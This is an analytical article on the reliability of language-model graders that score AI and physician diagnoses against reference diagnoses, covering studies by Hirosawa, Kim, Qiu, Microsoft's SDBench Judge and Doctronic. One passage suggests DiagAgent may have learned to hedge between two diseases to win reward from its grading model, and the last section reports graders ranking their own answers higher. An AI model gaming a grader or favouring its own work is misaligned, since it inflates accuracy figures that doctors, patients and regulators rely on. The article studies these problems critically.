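GPT-4 passed 77% of the lists that physicians accepted and failed 94% of those they rejected, for a kappa of 0.63. Physicians found the reference diagnosis in 70% of the lists and GPT-4 found it in 56%, so a study that relied on GPT-4 alone would have reported an accuracy 14 percentage points too low. In the Google study, the grader's total was higher than the specialists'. Yes-or-no graders can evidently err in either direction, so researchers can't apply the same correction to all of them.

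Hirosawa attributes the missed diagnoses mainly to GPT-4's reliance on patterns in the text. GPT-4 may also have overlooked matches more easily because it had to search ten diagnoses at once and give the position of the match, whereas Med-PaLM 2 checked one diagnosis at a time.

Kim and colleagues report that the grader made 17 errors in 140 cases, but not how many were false passes and how many were false fails. They allowed for the errors by widening the margin of error around each model's accuracy. GPT-4o, for example, scored 79.6% with a margin of 2.3 points, compared with about 1.8 points from sampling alone. The extra half point is enough only if false passes and false fails roughly balance. If all 17 errors were false passes, the grader would have overstated accuracy in the sample by 12 points. If there were nine false fails for every false pass, as in Hirosawa's study, it would have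 understated accuracy by about 10 points.

An error that affects every model equally would not change their ranking. However, Llama-3-70B was also one of the 16 models ranked, so it graded its own answers. It came second with 73.2%, ten points ahead of the next open-source model. If the 140 responses were spread evenly across the models, only about nine were its own, far too few to show whether it graded them differently.

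Hirosawa reports kappa separately for each diagnosing system: 0.67 for Bard's lists, 0.63 for Llama 2's, and 0.47 for GPT-4's own. The lower figure could mean that GPT-4 misjudges its own work. But kappa also tends to fall when most answers are correct, and GPT-4's lists may well have contained the right diagnosis most often. Hirosawa doesn't give the four counts behind each kappa, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. The study also used two versions of GPT-4 as the grader between September 11 and October 6, 2023, so its kappas may average over both versions.

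### How often the physicians agreed

The two physicians in Hirosawa's study gave the same verdict on 88.8% of lists, with a kappa of 0.75. GPT-4 matched the final verdict on 82.1%. In the abstract, Hirosawa calls GPT-4 comparable to physicians, but the better reading is the one in the discussion, that GPT-4 didn't reach the same level of agreement.

Borderline lists can't explain all of GPT-4's errors. The physicians initially disagreed on 132 lists, and GPT-4 disagreed with the final verdict on 210. Even if it got all 132 wrong, the other 78 errors would be on lists where the two physicians had independently agreed.

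In the Eurorad study, the three radiologists agreed on all 20 responses they had in common. Kim and colleagues take this as complete consensus, but 20 responses are too few to show that radiologists almost never disagree. They could still disagree on up to about 14% of responses (the exact 95% upper limit, which the rule of three approximates). That is slightly more than the grader's error rate of 12%, so we can't tell from this study whether Llama-3-70B was less reliable than another radiologist would have been.

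Qiu and colleagues report that GPT-4o matched the physician consensus on 100% of diagnoses, compared with 92.67% for the physicians. The second figure averages how often each of the three physicians agreed with the majority verdict (82%, 100% and 96%), which their own votes had helped to form. It does not measure how often the physicians agreed with one another.

The agreement between physicians can be worked out from these numbers. A majority of three means that at most one physician can dissent on any case. Physician 1 dissented 18 times, Physician 2 never and Physician 3 four times, so there were 22 different cases with a dissent, and all three agreed on the other 78. The pairs therefore agreed as follows:

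- Physicians 1 and 2: 82%
- Physicians 1 and 3: 78%
- Physicians 2 and 3: 96%

The average is about 85%, not 93%. (With 12 physicians on the panel, each label may cover more than one person, but the arithmetic is the same.)

This result favors GPT-4o. Because it matched the consensus every time, its average agreement with an individual physician was also 92.67%, whereas the physicians agreed with one another 85% of the time. Comparing these two figures avoids the unfair comparison between a majority verdict and one person's marks. But most of the gap comes from Physician 1. The other two agreed with each other 96% of the time, so GPT-4o may only have been as consistent as a careful physician.

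In the same results, GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus is given as 96.67% for another yes-or-no task, checking whether a recommended test was on the reference list. This is odd, because a single comparison of 100 instances can only produce a whole-number percentage. The figure must come from a different sample size, some kind of average or a mistake. It doesn't show that the diagnosis figures are wrong, but it would be good to see the underlying marks.

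### What 100 out of 100 rules out

By the rule of three, GPT-4o's overall error rate is unlikely to exceed 3% for answers like those in the sample. Errors that rare, if spread evenly across systems, could not explain DiagAgent's 62.7% to 51.5% lead over the next-best model on the main hospital dataset.

The upper limit is much higher for false passes, but calculating it requires knowing how many of the 100 diagnoses physicians rejected, which Qiu and colleagues don't report. They also don't say which evaluations and models the diagnoses came from. When DiagAgent had to order its own tests on the hospital cases, GPT-4o marked about 37 in 100 of its diagnoses wrong. A sample with that share of wrong diagnoses would put the upper limit for false passes at about 8%. When the researchers supplied the earlier test results on cases from other sources, about 7 in 100 were wrong, which would put the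 limit at about 35%.

The same problem arises if the 100 instances came from many models. The paper compares DiagAgent with 13 other systems. If all 14 supplied equal shares, only about seven of the diagnoses were DiagAgent's. Even if the grader made no errors on those seven, its error rate on DiagAgent's answers could again be as high as 35%. A better check to support the comparison between systems would use 100 answers from DiagAgent and 100 from its closest rival, with plenty of wrong diagnoses in each set.

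### Why the figures differ

Chance can't explain the range from 82% to 100%. A grader with the Eurorad study's 88% agreement would get 100 out of 100 about once in 400,000 attempts. The studies also differed in several other ways at once, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

GPT-4o was a newer model than Hirosawa's GPT-4, and its task was easier because it compared one diagnosis with one reference and had no list to search. The cases were probably also easier to match. Qiu and colleagues built each hospital case around a single primary condition, and their published examples include appendicitis and a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. Journals and teaching libraries tend to choose unusual cases, whose diagnoses often have longer and more specific names. Kim and colleagues also removed the 2,894 Eurorad cases in which the description revealed the diagnosis.

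The way physicians reached a consensus also affected the agreement rate. On the same 100 answers, GPT-4o's rate would have been 82%, the same as in Hirosawa's study, if Physician 1 had checked it alone. It would have been 100% with Physician 2 alone and 96% with Physician 3 alone. The majority vote overruled Physician 1 on every disagreement with GPT-4o, whereas in Hirosawa's study the third physician alone decided all 132 disputed lists.

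Finally, Qiu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to accept other names for the same disease, ignore the cause of the disease, and accept answers that added complications to the correct diagnosis. Under the second rule, "bacterial endocarditis" could pass when the reference is "fungal endocarditis", even though the two need different drugs. Physicians who follow the same rule will agree with the grader, so lenient rules can raise agreement while making the accuracy figure less useful to a doctor.

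One of DiagAgent's published answers shows the difficulty. The patient had cellulitis, a skin infection, but DiagAgent's final diagnosis left open whether the infection was cellulitis or osteomyelitis, a bone infection that usually needs much longer treatment. Qiu and colleagues present this diagnosis as correct. It would probably have failed under the stricter rule in *MedRoundsQA*, which requires an answer to settle clearly on the right disease.

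DiagAgent may even have learned to hedge by naming two diseases. During training, it received a reward whenever another model, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted its diagnosis using the same matching prompt, and naming two diseases is an easy way to earn that reward more often. The paper doesn't test whether this happened, and it reports no physician check of Qwen2.5-72B's grading. A simple first step would be to count how often DiagAgent and the models it was compared with name more than one disease.

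## Microsoft's Judge for sequential diagnosis

A pass-or-fail grader needs a rule for diagnoses that are nearly right. The yes-or-no graders above had a short rule or none, but Microsoft researchers wrote a longer one for their automated grader, the Judge. The Judge scores each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and whether a nearly right diagnosis passes depends largely on whether the mistake would change the patient's care. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) used the Judge to compare AI systems with physicians, and had other physicians check 112 of its verdicts.

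### Revealing a case step by step

The diagnoses come from SDBench, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The diagnosing system then asks questions and orders tests before giving one final diagnosis.

A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only what the system asks for. If the system orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

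Microsoft also built a diagnosing system, MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator), in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One role ranks the likely diseases, for example, and another argues against the leading one. The most accurate version, running on OpenAI's o3, scored 85.5% on the 304 cases. Twenty-one physicians from the US and UK attempted the 56 newest cases and averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%. They were all generalists, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

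Those two averages come from different sets of cases, but this explains little of the gap, because MAI-DxO on o3 also scored 83.9% on the 56 newest cases.

### The five levels

The Judge is also o3 and uses a scoring guide that physicians wrote. It compares the submitted diagnosis with the reference diagnosis on disease, cause, site in the body, specificity and completeness. The table paraphrases the guide and applies it to an invented case of bacterial infection, whose reference diagnosis is "infective endocarditis of the aortic valve due to *Staphylococcus aureus*". The example answers are also invented.

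| Score | What the guide requires | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same diagnosis, or a correct and more specific version | "*Staph. aureus* infection of the aortic valve" |
| 4 | The right disease with a lesser detail missing or slightly wrong, and largely the same management | "Bacterial endocarditis of the aortic valve" |
| 3 | The right general category, but with a major error in cause, site or detail, or with an unrelated diagnosis added | "Fungal endocarditis of the aortic valve" |
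| 2 | Only a superficial likeness, such as an effect of the disease without its cause | "Leaking aortic valve" |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap | "Kidney stones" |

A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. "Bacterial endocarditis" passes because doctors would take blood cultures and start antibiotics that cover *Staphylococcus aureus* while waiting for the results. "Fungal endocarditis" fails because antifungal drugs would leave the infection untreated. "Leaking aortic valve" is true of many patients with endocarditis, but a doctor who stopped there would miss the infection. One of the real reference diagnoses is a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a hormonally active tumour, and an answer that gave only the low blood sugar would probably score 2 for the same reason.

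This is a sensible way to decide how specific a diagnosis has to be. The Bond scale rates how close an answer is to the actual diagnosis, and physicians can argue about closeness without settling it. Whether the patient's care would change is a more definite question. The answer also has to name the right disease, so calling a kidney infection pneumonia fails even if the same antibiotic might treat both.

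The guide also penalizes hedging, since an answer that adds an unrelated disease to the correct one gets a 3 and fails. DiagAgent's answer of "cellulitis or osteomyelitis" might well have failed under this guide.

But the test doesn't settle every case, because the answer depends on who makes the decision and when. Nori and colleagues give "bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus*" as descriptions that would lead to identical treatment. That is roughly true on the first day. Once the cultures come back, the species helps determine which antibiotic the patient gets and for how long.

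Or suppose the reference is "Hodgkin lymphoma" and the answer is "lymphoma". A family doctor would send the patient to a specialist either way, but the specialist would choose different drugs for different lymphomas. This could matter for the comparison with physicians, because 17 of the 21 worked in primary care.

Levels 3 and 4 can also overlap. Most cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease with no cure, are sporadic, meaning they arise by chance, but a few are inherited. If the system calls an inherited case sporadic, the patient's treatment stays the same, which suggests a 4. However, the guide assigns a 3 to a major error in cause that would alter the tests or the prognosis, and an inherited case would call for genetic testing. Two careful physicians could reasonably disagree about whether the diagnosis gets a 3 or a passing score of 4.

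The Judge has the full case file, unlike a grader that sees only two disease names, so it can check whether an extra detail is right. It needs to do this before giving a 5 to an answer more specific than the reference. The check is harder when the detail comes from a result the Gatekeeper invented. In one case, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which immune cells build up in bones and organs. The Gatekeeper had invented leg X-rays showing typical bone changes. If MAI-DxO had added "with bone involvement" to its answer, the Judge might have found no support for it in the published case. That would probably have lowered the score only from 5 to 4, which is still a pass.

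### Checking 112 diagnoses

Physicians at Microsoft, called the reviewers here, graded two sets of 56 diagnoses. One set contained the answers from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO to the 56 newest cases. For the other, the researchers randomly selected one answer to each case from the 764 that participants had submitted.

Nori and colleagues converted the Judge's and the reviewers' scores to pass or fail and calculated Cohen's kappa, which was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 0.87 for the participants'. Overall, the Judge and the reviewers agreed on 107 of 112 diagnoses (96%). In four of the five disagreements, the reviewers thought the Judge had failed a correct diagnosis.

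Based on the kappas, the Judge seems to have been considerably worse at grading AI diagnoses than human ones. The paper doesn't give the counts behind the kappas, but the published figures are enough to reconstruct most of those counts.

### Reconstructing the two kappas

Another way to write kappa is

kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

If the Judge and the reviewers each pass a share p of the diagnoses, they will disagree by chance on about 2p(1 − p) of them. If three of the five disagreements concerned MAI-DxO, the observed disagreement would be 3/56, or 5.4%. A kappa of 0.70 would then require the disagreement expected by chance to be about 18%. Solving 2p(1 − p) = 0.18 gives p ≈ 0.90, so about 90% of MAI-DxO's diagnoses would have been correct.

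The other two disagreements are 3.6% of the participants' set. For kappa to be 0.87, the disagreement expected by chance must be about 27%, which means that about 16% or 84% of the diagnoses were graded correct. The participants' average accuracy was 19.9%, so the lower value must be the right one.

The closest whole-number counts are:

| | MAI-DxO's diagnoses | Participants' diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
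| Judge and reviewers both pass | 49 | 8 |
| Judge and reviewers both fail | 4 | 46 |
| Disagreements | 3 | 2 |
| Agreement rate | 94.6% | 96.4% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 18% | 27% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.87 |

These counts are reconstructed, not published. They assume that each kappa covers all 56 diagnoses and that the reviewers gave one verdict on each. Under those assumptions, no other split of the five disagreements produces these kappas, because a single disagreement among 56 diagnoses can't produce a kappa of 0.87, and one or two can't produce 0.70. The counts also fit the rest of the paper, since they imply that the Judge passed 88% or 89% of MAI-DxO's answers, close to the 85.5% that MAI-DxO scored on all 304 cases.

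The agreement rates are less than two percentage points apart, so most of the difference in kappa comes from the higher share of correct answers in MAI-DxO's set, which lowers kappa as described earlier. With three disagreements instead of two, the participants' kappa would have been about 0.81, so the extra disagreement explains roughly a third of the gap. The figures are also sensitive to single grades. If the Judge had passed one of the correct MAI-DxO diagnoses it failed, MAI-DxO's kappa would have risen from 0.70 to about 0.78.

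### What the sample could detect

The check had some good features. It covered all 56 of MAI-DxO's answers, which left no room to pick easy ones. It used only one participant's answer per case, which kept a few awkward cases from dominating the set of participants' answers. The developers had also kept the cases hidden from themselves until they finished designing the system.

The sample was still too small to show how often the Judge passes wrong diagnoses from MAI-DxO. In the reconstruction, the reviewers rejected only four or five of MAI-DxO's diagnoses. Even if there were four and the Judge failed them all, its true rate of passing wrong diagnoses could be as high as about 53%.

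The participants' set contained 46 or 47 wrong diagnoses, and the Judge passed at most one of them. This is much better evidence, but only for the kinds of mistakes participants made. A stumped generalist may name an entirely different disease, which is easy to mark wrong. A strong AI system may be more likely to name the right disease with the wrong cause, which a lenient grader would pass.

The researchers could have found more wrong answers by also grading GPT-4o's answers to the same 56 newest cases. GPT-4o, one of 15 off-the-shelf models they tested, scored 49.3% on the full benchmark, so more than 20 of those answers would probably have been wrong. Grading them would also have shown whether the Judge works on a second AI system. The published check covered only MAI-DxO, although the paper uses the Judge to compare all the models.

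The Judge's errors matter most when the scores are close. The standard version of MAI-DxO running on o3 scored 81.9%, compared with 78.6% for o3 alone, a difference of about 10 cases out of 304. An error rate of 3 in 56 would mean about 16 wrong verdicts in 304. If those errors fell mostly on one of the two systems, they could create the difference or hide a larger one. Nori and colleagues didn't find this gain in accuracy statistically significant. The Judge and the MAI-DxO version in the check both ran on o3, so self-preference is possible. The MIRA and Penda studies examine that problem directly.

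The reviewers worked for the company whose system they were grading. They may well have been fair, but the paper omits details that would help readers assess this. It doesn't report how many physicians graded each diagnosis, how they reached a single verdict, or whether they knew which answers came from MAI-DxO. Reviewers who knew might have graded its borderline answers generously, which would make the Judge look too strict. The paper also doesn't report whether the reviewers had helped write the scoring guide. If they had, outside physicians might have agreed with the Judge less often, because people who wrote a rule tend to agree on what it means.

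The paper also doesn't report how often the reviewers agreed with one another. The Judge's 96% may be less impressive than it looks. Most of the participants' answers were wrong, and many may have been obviously wrong, so two physicians might have agreed on nearly all of them.

### Who loses from a strict Judge?

If the Judge is too strict, MAI-DxO's published accuracy is probably too low. But a strict Judge also fails correct answers from physicians, and the comparison between MAI-DxO and physicians depends on both scores.

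The paper doesn't say which set contained the one disagreement in which the Judge was apparently too lenient. The reconstruction therefore leaves two possibilities:

| Set with the lenient verdict | MAI-DxO: Judge's passes | MAI-DxO: reviewers' passes | Participants: Judge's passes | Participants: reviewers' passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO's | 50 (89%) | 51 (91%) | 8 (14%) | 10 (18%) |
| Participants' | 49 (88%) | 52 (93%) | 9 (16%) | 9 (16%) |

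In the first case, using the reviewers' verdicts would shrink MAI-DxO's lead from 75 points to 73, and in the second it would widen the lead from 71 to 77. Both changes are small compared with the lead.

Strict grading can also generally be expected to lower the better side's score more, because the better side has more correct answers that could be wrongly failed. If the Judge wrongly failed 5% of everyone's correct diagnoses, a system that was right 90% of the time would lose 4.5 percentage points, while a group that was right 20% of the time would lose one.

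This assumes that the Judge is equally strict with both. A busy doctor typing into a chat window may write "lymphoma" and mean the obvious type, while a language model usually names the type. The check provides little evidence about this, because it included only nine or ten correct answers from participants. If the Judge passed eight of ten, the 95% Wilson interval for its pass rate on participants' correct diagnoses runs from about 49% to 94%. At the bottom of that range, the participants' true accuracy would be about 41% instead of 19.9%. Even under this very pessimistic assumption, MAI-DxO would be about twice as accurate, so the main result would hold.

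### The 2026 version in *Science*

*Science* published a new version of the study on October 22, 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, where the 2025 paper had made it four times as accurate. The main reason seems to be that some physicians could now look things up. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the accuracy figures, which include a new set of more typical emergency department cases:

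| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, with textbooks and online references | – | 36% |
| Journal cases, without references | 83% | 22% |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

Access to references raised the physicians' scores on the journal cases by 14 points, far more than any correction for the Judge's strictness in the 2025 check would. If the physicians again attempted only some of the journal cases, the 83% and 36% also come from different case sets, and a fair comparison would use MAI-DxO's score on the cases the physicians saw.

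The diagnosing models have changed as well. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, that MAI-DxO did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models. How well the Judge graded o3's answers is therefore only a rough guide to how well it grades answers from these models.

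The Judge seems to work in much the same way. The project page for the *Science* version, *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues), describes the same five-point scale and pass mark of 4. It reports no new comparison of the Judge with physicians, for either the newer models or the hospital cases.

The hospital cases most need their own check. They come from MIMIC, a collection of de-identified patient records. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the collection's emergency department database, which covers about 425,000 stays between 2011 and 2019 at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital in the Boston study. In that study, the two physicians' scores matched much less often for emergency patients than for journal cases.

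One part of the scoring guide could also cause correct answers to fail on hospital records. An emergency patient may have both pneumonia and heart failure. If the reference names only the pneumonia, the Judge could treat an answer that correctly names both as the right diagnosis plus an unrelated one, which scores 3 and fails. The case file might help the Judge score such an answer correctly, but only a test on such patients would show how often it does.

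The Judge's errors could also matter more here because the scores are closer together. If it never passes a wrong diagnosis, but passes only 95% of MAI-DxO's correct ones and 80% of the physicians', true accuracy would be about 84% for MAI-DxO and 59% for the physicians, and the lead would fall from 33 points to 25. Those pass rates are roughly in line with the reconstruction that is less favourable to the physicians. If the Judge instead passed only 49% of the physicians' correct diagnoses, the bottom of the Wilson interval, their true accuracy would be about 96%, higher than MAI-DxO's. That is very unlikely, but the 2025 check included too few correct answers from physicians to rule it out.

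Outside researchers could run the missing check. Microsoft has published the Judge's code and prompts, and researchers who complete PhysioNet's training and accept its data agreement can get the hospital cases. They would also need the diagnoses that the physicians submitted, or new ones. At the reported accuracies, the Judge would have passed about 47 of 100 random physician answers and 80 of 100 random MAI-DxO answers. That sample would be enough to estimate how strictly the Judge grades each group, although its false-pass rate for MAI-DxO would be based on only about 20 wrong answers.

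## Reviewing only the disagreements: the Doctronic urgent-care study

In the Microsoft check, physicians graded both diagnoses the Judge had passed and diagnoses it had failed. Showing them only the fails takes less physician time. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) took this approach in a study of 500 urgent-care visits. An automated grader matched an AI's top diagnosis to the treating clinician's in 81% of visits, and a physician then reviewed the visits where it found no match. This review could reveal matches the grader had missed, but not matches it had wrongly accepted.

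The AI is called Doctronic, and so is the company that sells it. All eight authors own shares in the company.

### The visits and the grader

The 500 visits were consecutive telehealth appointments from the first week of March 2025. Sinus infections, flu and bronchitis were the most common problems. Each patient first described their symptoms to Doctronic in a text chat. Doctronic then wrote a note with the patient's history, at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician (a physician or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner) received this note, saw the patient by video and wrote a separate note.

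The clinician's diagnosis served as the reference. The grader, a model the paper calls GPT-4.0, read both notes and decided whether the top diagnoses matched. It also judged that at least one of Doctronic's top four diagnoses matched the clinician's in 95.4% of visits, and that the treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%.

While developing the grader's prompts, the researchers had people evaluate some randomly selected pairs of notes. Those pairs may have included matches, but the paper doesn't report how many there were or how often the people agreed with the grader. The only published results of physician review are for the mismatches.

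### What the physician found

One board-certified physician reviewed 97 mismatches, using both notes and medical reference material. The physician decided why the notes differed, which diagnosis was more likely correct, and whether the two diagnoses were really the same.

| Physician's finding | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic's note was better | 35 | 36.1% |
| The clinician's note was better | 9 | 9.3% |
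| The diagnoses were the same | 36 | 37.1% |
| Impossible to tell which was better | 17 | 17.5% |

The abstract calls the diagnoses in the last two groups equivalent, but that is true only of the group of 36. The group of 17 includes pairs such as contact dermatitis (a skin reaction) and mild cellulitis (a bacterial infection that needs antibiotics).

The paper also reports 405 matches and 97 mismatches, which add up to 502 visits instead of 500. If the 97 is right, there were 403 matches, or 80.6%, which also rounds to 81%. The calculations below use 403, but using 405 would barely change them.

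The 35-to-9 result in Doctronic's favour is weaker than it looks. The only reviewer was a physician, and the paper doesn't say whether they worked for the company. Doctronic's notes were so uniform that the physician could recognize them after a few pairs, so the researchers gave up on blinding. Doctronic's own account, *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* (2025), wrongly states that the evaluators didn't know which notes came from which source.

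The physician was also comparing whole notes, and a fuller note can be better even if its top diagnosis is wrong. In one published example, a 42-year-old woman had pain in her side and had just finished antibiotics for a urinary infection. Doctronic listed kidney stones first and a kidney infection second, and recommended urine tests and a CT scan. The clinician wrote only "flank pain" and advised ibuprofen and watching for further symptoms. The physician understandably preferred Doctronic's note, but the paper doesn't report whether the woman had a kidney stone.

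### What the review could not find

Checking only some of the cases is called partial verification. It causes trouble when the verdict under test decides which cases get checked, as it did here:

| | Physician: same diagnosis | Physician: different diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: match | ? | ? | 403 |
| Grader: mismatch | 36 (false fails) | 61 | 97 |

The physician reviewed only the bottom row, which contains every false fail but would not contain any false passes. The review showed that 37% of the grader's fails were wrong, but the error rate among its passes is unknown.

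Adding the 36 false fails to the 403 matches raises concordance, the share of visits in which the diagnoses match, to 87.8%. Also counting the 17 undecided visits as matches, as the abstract's wording suggests, raises it to about 91%. Neither figure accounts for false passes. If 5% of the 403 matches were false, the original concordance would fall from 80.6% to 76.6%, but the review's results would be the same because it covered only the disagreements.

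The next table corrects for both kinds of error. Every row fits what the physician found.

| False passes among the 403 matches | Grader's specificity | Corrected concordance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 87.8% |
| 20 (5%) | 75% | 83.8% |
| 36 (9%) | 63% | 80.6% |
| 60 (15%) | 50% | 75.8% |

Makers of laboratory tests have run into the same problem. When a new test disagrees with an older one, some of them settle the disagreement with a third test and then update the results. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls this practice discrepant resolution and advises against it. In its worked example, two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. Retesting the nine disagreements and updating the results raises agreement to 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the patients they agreed on, so the new test was right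 for only 96.4% of patients.

Updating the results this way cannot lower agreement, because cases can move from disagreement to agreement but not back. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would raise agreement. Reclassifying Doctronic's 97 mismatches by coin flip would have raised concordance from 80.6% to about 90%.

Hayat and colleagues kept 81% as their headline figure and reported the physician's findings separately, as the FDA recommends. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* is more explicit about the limits of rechecking disagreements. A third test supported the new system in 64% of 86 disagreements, but the researchers warn that this doesn't establish which result was correct, and they left the original results unchanged.

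### Were false passes likely?

The grader's instructions were lenient in places. Under them, "leg swelling" and "DVT" (deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot) counted as a match. Leg swelling has many causes, including heart failure, and a clinician who wrote only "leg swelling" may not have suspected a clot, which can be fatal if it reaches the lungs. The grader was also supposed to reject pairs of diagnoses that would lead to fundamentally different treatment, so the prompt could have justified either verdict on this pair. The prompt also included a step comparing every diagnosis in one note with every diagnosis in the other, although the verdict was supposed to depend only on the top ones. A match lower down the list could have led the grader to count the notes as agreeing.

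"Flank pain" and "kidney stones" are also a symptom and a possible cause, so the grader could have passed them under the leg-swelling rule. The grader failed them, so the physician reviewed the case and judged the clinician's note to be worse. If the grader had passed them, the visit would have counted as agreement and nobody would have reviewed it.

However, the grader was sometimes stricter than its instructions. It did not match "viral infection" with "viral pharyngitis" (a viral sore throat), although the prompt allowed one diagnosis to be a more specific form of the other. A strict grader may make few false matches. When Hirosawa used GPT-4 to grade lists of diagnoses, the model failed many lists that physicians accepted, but only about 3% of its passes were false. The same rate here would mean about 13 false matches, which is a reasonable guess, although Hirosawa's grader had different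 instructions and cases.

### Why review the disagreements at all?

Reviewing the disagreements is an efficient way to find false fails. If the physician had read 97 visits chosen at random from the 500, the sample would have included only about seven of the 36 false fails. By reading all the mismatches, the physician found every false fail and learned that they happened mostly because clinicians had written vague diagnoses. The researchers could use this to improve the prompt.

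Reviewing only the disagreements saves work, but it misses false matches, which inflate the product's measured concordance. A company that wants to show high concordance has a strong incentive to look for missed matches, but its customers and regulators also need to know about false ones.

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025), which Hayat and colleagues cite, had already shown a way to do both. It compared an AI made by the company K Health with physicians in 461 virtual urgent-care visits. Reviewers examined all 199 visits where the AI and physician differed and a random 85 of the 262 where they agreed, and the analysis weighted the 85 to represent all 262. At least two reviewers scored each case. They needed a third for 114 of the 199 disagreements but only 2 of the 85 agreements, so the agreements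 took much less work to settle. This study was not independent either, since K Health paid for it and K Health employees took part in the reviewing.

In the Doctronic study, reviewing a random sample of 100 matches would have roughly doubled the physician's workload. If five of the 100 were false, the 95% Wilson interval for the false share would run from about 2% to 11%, which would put the corrected concordance between about 79% and 86%. If none were false, the rule of three would limit the false share to about 3%, and concordance would be at least 85%. Either result would provide a useful lower limit, which the current range lacks.

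Mixing these matches with the mismatches and hiding the grader's verdicts would also help, since the physician in this study knew that the grader had marked every pair as a mismatch.

The 99.2% figure for treatment plans needs a check even more, because Utah officials said the 500-visit comparison helped inform their decision to go ahead with a current pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions (Medical Economics, 2026). The figure comes from the grader alone, and the paper reports no physician check of the 496 pairs of plans that the grader rated compatible.

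The pilot has better safeguards. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy in the first phase, and physicians will review a random sample of the AI's outputs in the last phase. Both methods can catch a bad approval that nobody has flagged. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months. Reviewing only the cases where the AI advised against renewal would have missed the other 9%. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review.

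### Agreement with one clinician

Even a perfect grader could only have shown how often Doctronic agreed with the clinician. When they agree, both can be wrong.

Agreement was also easier to reach because the clinicians had Doctronic's note before they saw the patient. In all four published examples, the clinician's note refers to Doctronic's intake, usually for the medical history, and one clinician also went over Doctronic's plan of care with the patient. If Doctronic attributes a patient's headache to a sinus infection and a busy clinician accepts that without much thought, the two diagnoses will match even if both are wrong.

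Hayat and colleagues acknowledge this risk and state that their findings show agreement, not accuracy. Doctronic nevertheless calls the 81% "primary diagnosis accuracy" in its public summary, although it mentions the limitation further down.

A disagreement doesn't prove that the AI reasoned badly, either. In another published example, Doctronic diagnosed a 41-year-old woman's sore throat as viral, and the clinician diagnosed strep throat, a bacterial infection. The clinician had learned that the woman's daughter had been diagnosed with strep a few days earlier. The history Doctronic took doesn't mention this. Doctronic may have failed to ask, or the woman may have thought to mention it only later. The reviewing physician rated neither note as better.

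In the K Health study, reviewers rated the treating physicians' decisions as optimal in 67.1% of visits and as inadequate or potentially harmful in about 21%. The AI and the physician both received one of the two low ratings in about 5% of visits, or roughly 25 of the 461. The ratings covered tests, prescriptions and referrals as well as diagnoses, and the AI and the physician may have made different mistakes in some of those 25 visits. Still, shared errors at a similar rate would matter for a study that counts every match between the AI and the physician as a success.

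Hayat and colleagues didn't use later visits or test results to look for such errors, but they recommend that future studies follow patients up. For the woman with flank pain, a urine culture and a CT scan would probably have shown whether she had an infection, a stone or neither.

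## Does the grader favour AI? The MIRA and Penda studies

The physician in the Doctronic study could soon tell which notes the AI had written. An automated grader might do the same, or might give higher scores to an AI's writing style. If it grades AI answers more leniently than physicians' answers, it can create a false difference between the two or hide a real one, even when its overall agreement with physicians is high.

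Suppose an AI and a group of physicians each diagnose 100 patients and each get 80 right. The grader makes four mistakes on each side, so its agreement rate is 96%. The result depends on which way those mistakes go:

| Grader's mistakes | AI's score | Physicians' score | AI's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two false passes and two false fails on each side | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Four false passes for the AI, four false fails for the physicians | 84% | 76% | 8 points |
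| Four false fails for the AI, four false passes for the physicians | 76% | 84% | −8 points |

### Self-preference and shared habits

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own model's output, or that of related models, too highly. It is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing different graders' rankings of the same answer. Eight models from four developers each answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without labels showing which model had written them. Each ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did, by 1.22 places on average. Adding the labels made the effect slightly smaller, so the models were probably responding to the answers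 and not to their own names.

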